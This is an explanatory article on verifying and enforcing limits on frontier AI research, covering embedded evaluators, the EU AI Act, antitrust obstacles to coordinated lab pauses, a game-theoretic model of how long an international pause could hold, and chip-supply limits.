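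Nobody outside a lab can measure how fast AI is improving AI. Satellites can't detect an algorithm, and researchers can develop one with very little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could find every group of eight chips in the world.

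Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Some are ready to use, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Short-notice inspections also have a precedent, though not an encouraging one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand an inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

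Other methods need more work. An AI could read a lab's code and records and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had fooled it. Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run and reject any run that used unfamiliar methods. This would stop anyone who had secretly developed a better algorithm from using it on the biggest computers, which are the easiest to watch.

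Even evaluators who work inside a lab can measure its speed only roughly. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so an inspector could not have told whether the company had broken a rule limiting it to twice its speed a year earlier. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes is easier to check, because a lab's records should show when it first used a new model for research, provided they are complete.

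### Inspectors on the premises

Amodei modelled his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors. American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978. But as Dave Karpf objected, the evaluators are not backed by fines.

The case of Wells Fargo supports him. Staff there had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, so in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until 2025. People who want to pace AI have a similar limit in mind, and no evaluator could order one. But the scandal also shows that on-site inspectors aren't enough. Another regulator had examiners at the bank throughout, and its own review found that they had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had failed to follow them up.

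If evaluators can't punish a lab, their main power is to tell other people what they find. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic has since said that evaluators it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, but that it may comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

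Evaluators also rely on a lab's employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, but two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. An evaluator's owner can also have a strong financial reason not to upset a lab. Anthropic, for example, is paying Accenture, the consulting firm that owns its first embedded evaluator, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

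### A regulator with penalties

Unlike evaluators, the European Commission can penalise developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also fine developers, or require them to make a model safer, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

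The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a common rule now in force, since it binds every lab that sells in Europe, wherever the lab is based. But it doesn't limit the size of training runs or how much AI may contribute to building its successors. Its strongest penalty is to keep a model out of Europe, which would do little to deter a lab that used its best model only internally, to build the next one. The Commission also depends on developers to report their own training runs honestly.

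### When labs may agree to slow down

American labs that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including most deals between competitors to produce less. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this distinction to four kinds of pause:

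- A lab that pauses on its own breaks no law, because it has agreed nothing with anyone.
- Labs that sign a contract to pause whenever a model fails a safety test run a considerable risk of automatic condemnation.
- Labs might each sign up with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one lab's model fails. A court could still treat this as a joint restriction, though an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the labs' defence.
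- Labs that pause because a law requires it are safe.

Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* that a private antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of a pact to slow development on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the government's view, and they can win three times their losses.

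Felstead proposed several remedies. A 1993 law already keeps joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and limits damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to official review. It could also exempt the exchange of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments in February 2026 but had published no new guidelines when AI Central wrote about the gap. A lab can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. The head of its antitrust division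 said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq.

Official guidance would probably be enough for shared testing and warnings. It would give a joint slowdown less protection, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs and the next administration can withdraw it. Labs would need an act of Congress to make a pause legally safe.

### How long two countries could hold a pause

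Antitrust law does not prevent a treaty, and a country that slows down alone may raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of racing labs to two countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed. It rises to 87% if only the leader requires its researchers to use older AI models, a rule much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule delays the leader most at the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up.

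If both countries instead agree to pause and the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up in Gan's main example, which gives the leader that long to notice and restart. This is twice the follower's original lag, because 81% of its progress came from learning what the leader had discovered, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret effort that begins later catches up faster. The follower would need 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

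A shorter warning time requires more inspection, and neither country will pay an unlimited amount for it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, it stays hidden for *w* months with probability e^(−*m* × *w*). The expected payoff from cheating is then

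1 + 2.2 × e^(−*m* × *w*).

This is no better than 2.5 if the chance of staying hidden is 68% or less, which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.38. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. The warning time *w* must therefore be at least 0.38/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspection needed would lower each country's payoff by more than pausing raises it.

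Cheaper inspections or more cooperation on safety would make the pause last longer, and a slow response would shorten it:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
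| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause lasts five years.

Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and the dates depend on those values. The standard of deterrence is also low, because it only requires that cheating leave a country worse off on average. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which a nervous government might not accept. A more worrying problem is that the threat to restart the race can lack credibility. If leaders believed that a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader who caught a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so no amount of inspection would deter the rival. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough. At the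 baseline cost of inspection, the agreement would then hold for only about four more months.

### Which limits could hold

Governments could start checking the number and location of AI chips with existing methods, by counting new chips at a few factories and looking for large data centres by satellite. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their main data centres are and how capable their internal models have become, which would fit the dialogue they set up in September. Limiting the supply of new chips would also deal with the cause of Gan's shrinking warning time. If neither country added computing power during a pause, the follower's 12 months would not shrink.

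A limit on chips would also restrict harmless uses of AI, though. Unlike missile silos, the chips that train a dangerous model have other uses, such as running chatbots and searching for drugs. Inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing could borrow the SALT II rule and assume the worst of each one, but that would heavily burden everybody who uses AI safely. Better ways to verify what chips are doing would make it possible to ban large training runs and leave other uses alone. Thresholds based on a model's abilities also need better tests than anyone has today.

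A waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one would be moderately hard to check. Within one country, evaluators could start checking it from a lab's records if a law gave them access and punished labs for falsifying them. Checking it between countries would require foreign inspectors inside labs, which neither the United States nor China has offered to allow.

Limits on small-scale research and on secret government projects would depend mostly on trust. Scher considers whistleblowers and spies the most effective ways to discover such projects. Both work best when a project needs many people, and projects need fewer people when AI does the research.
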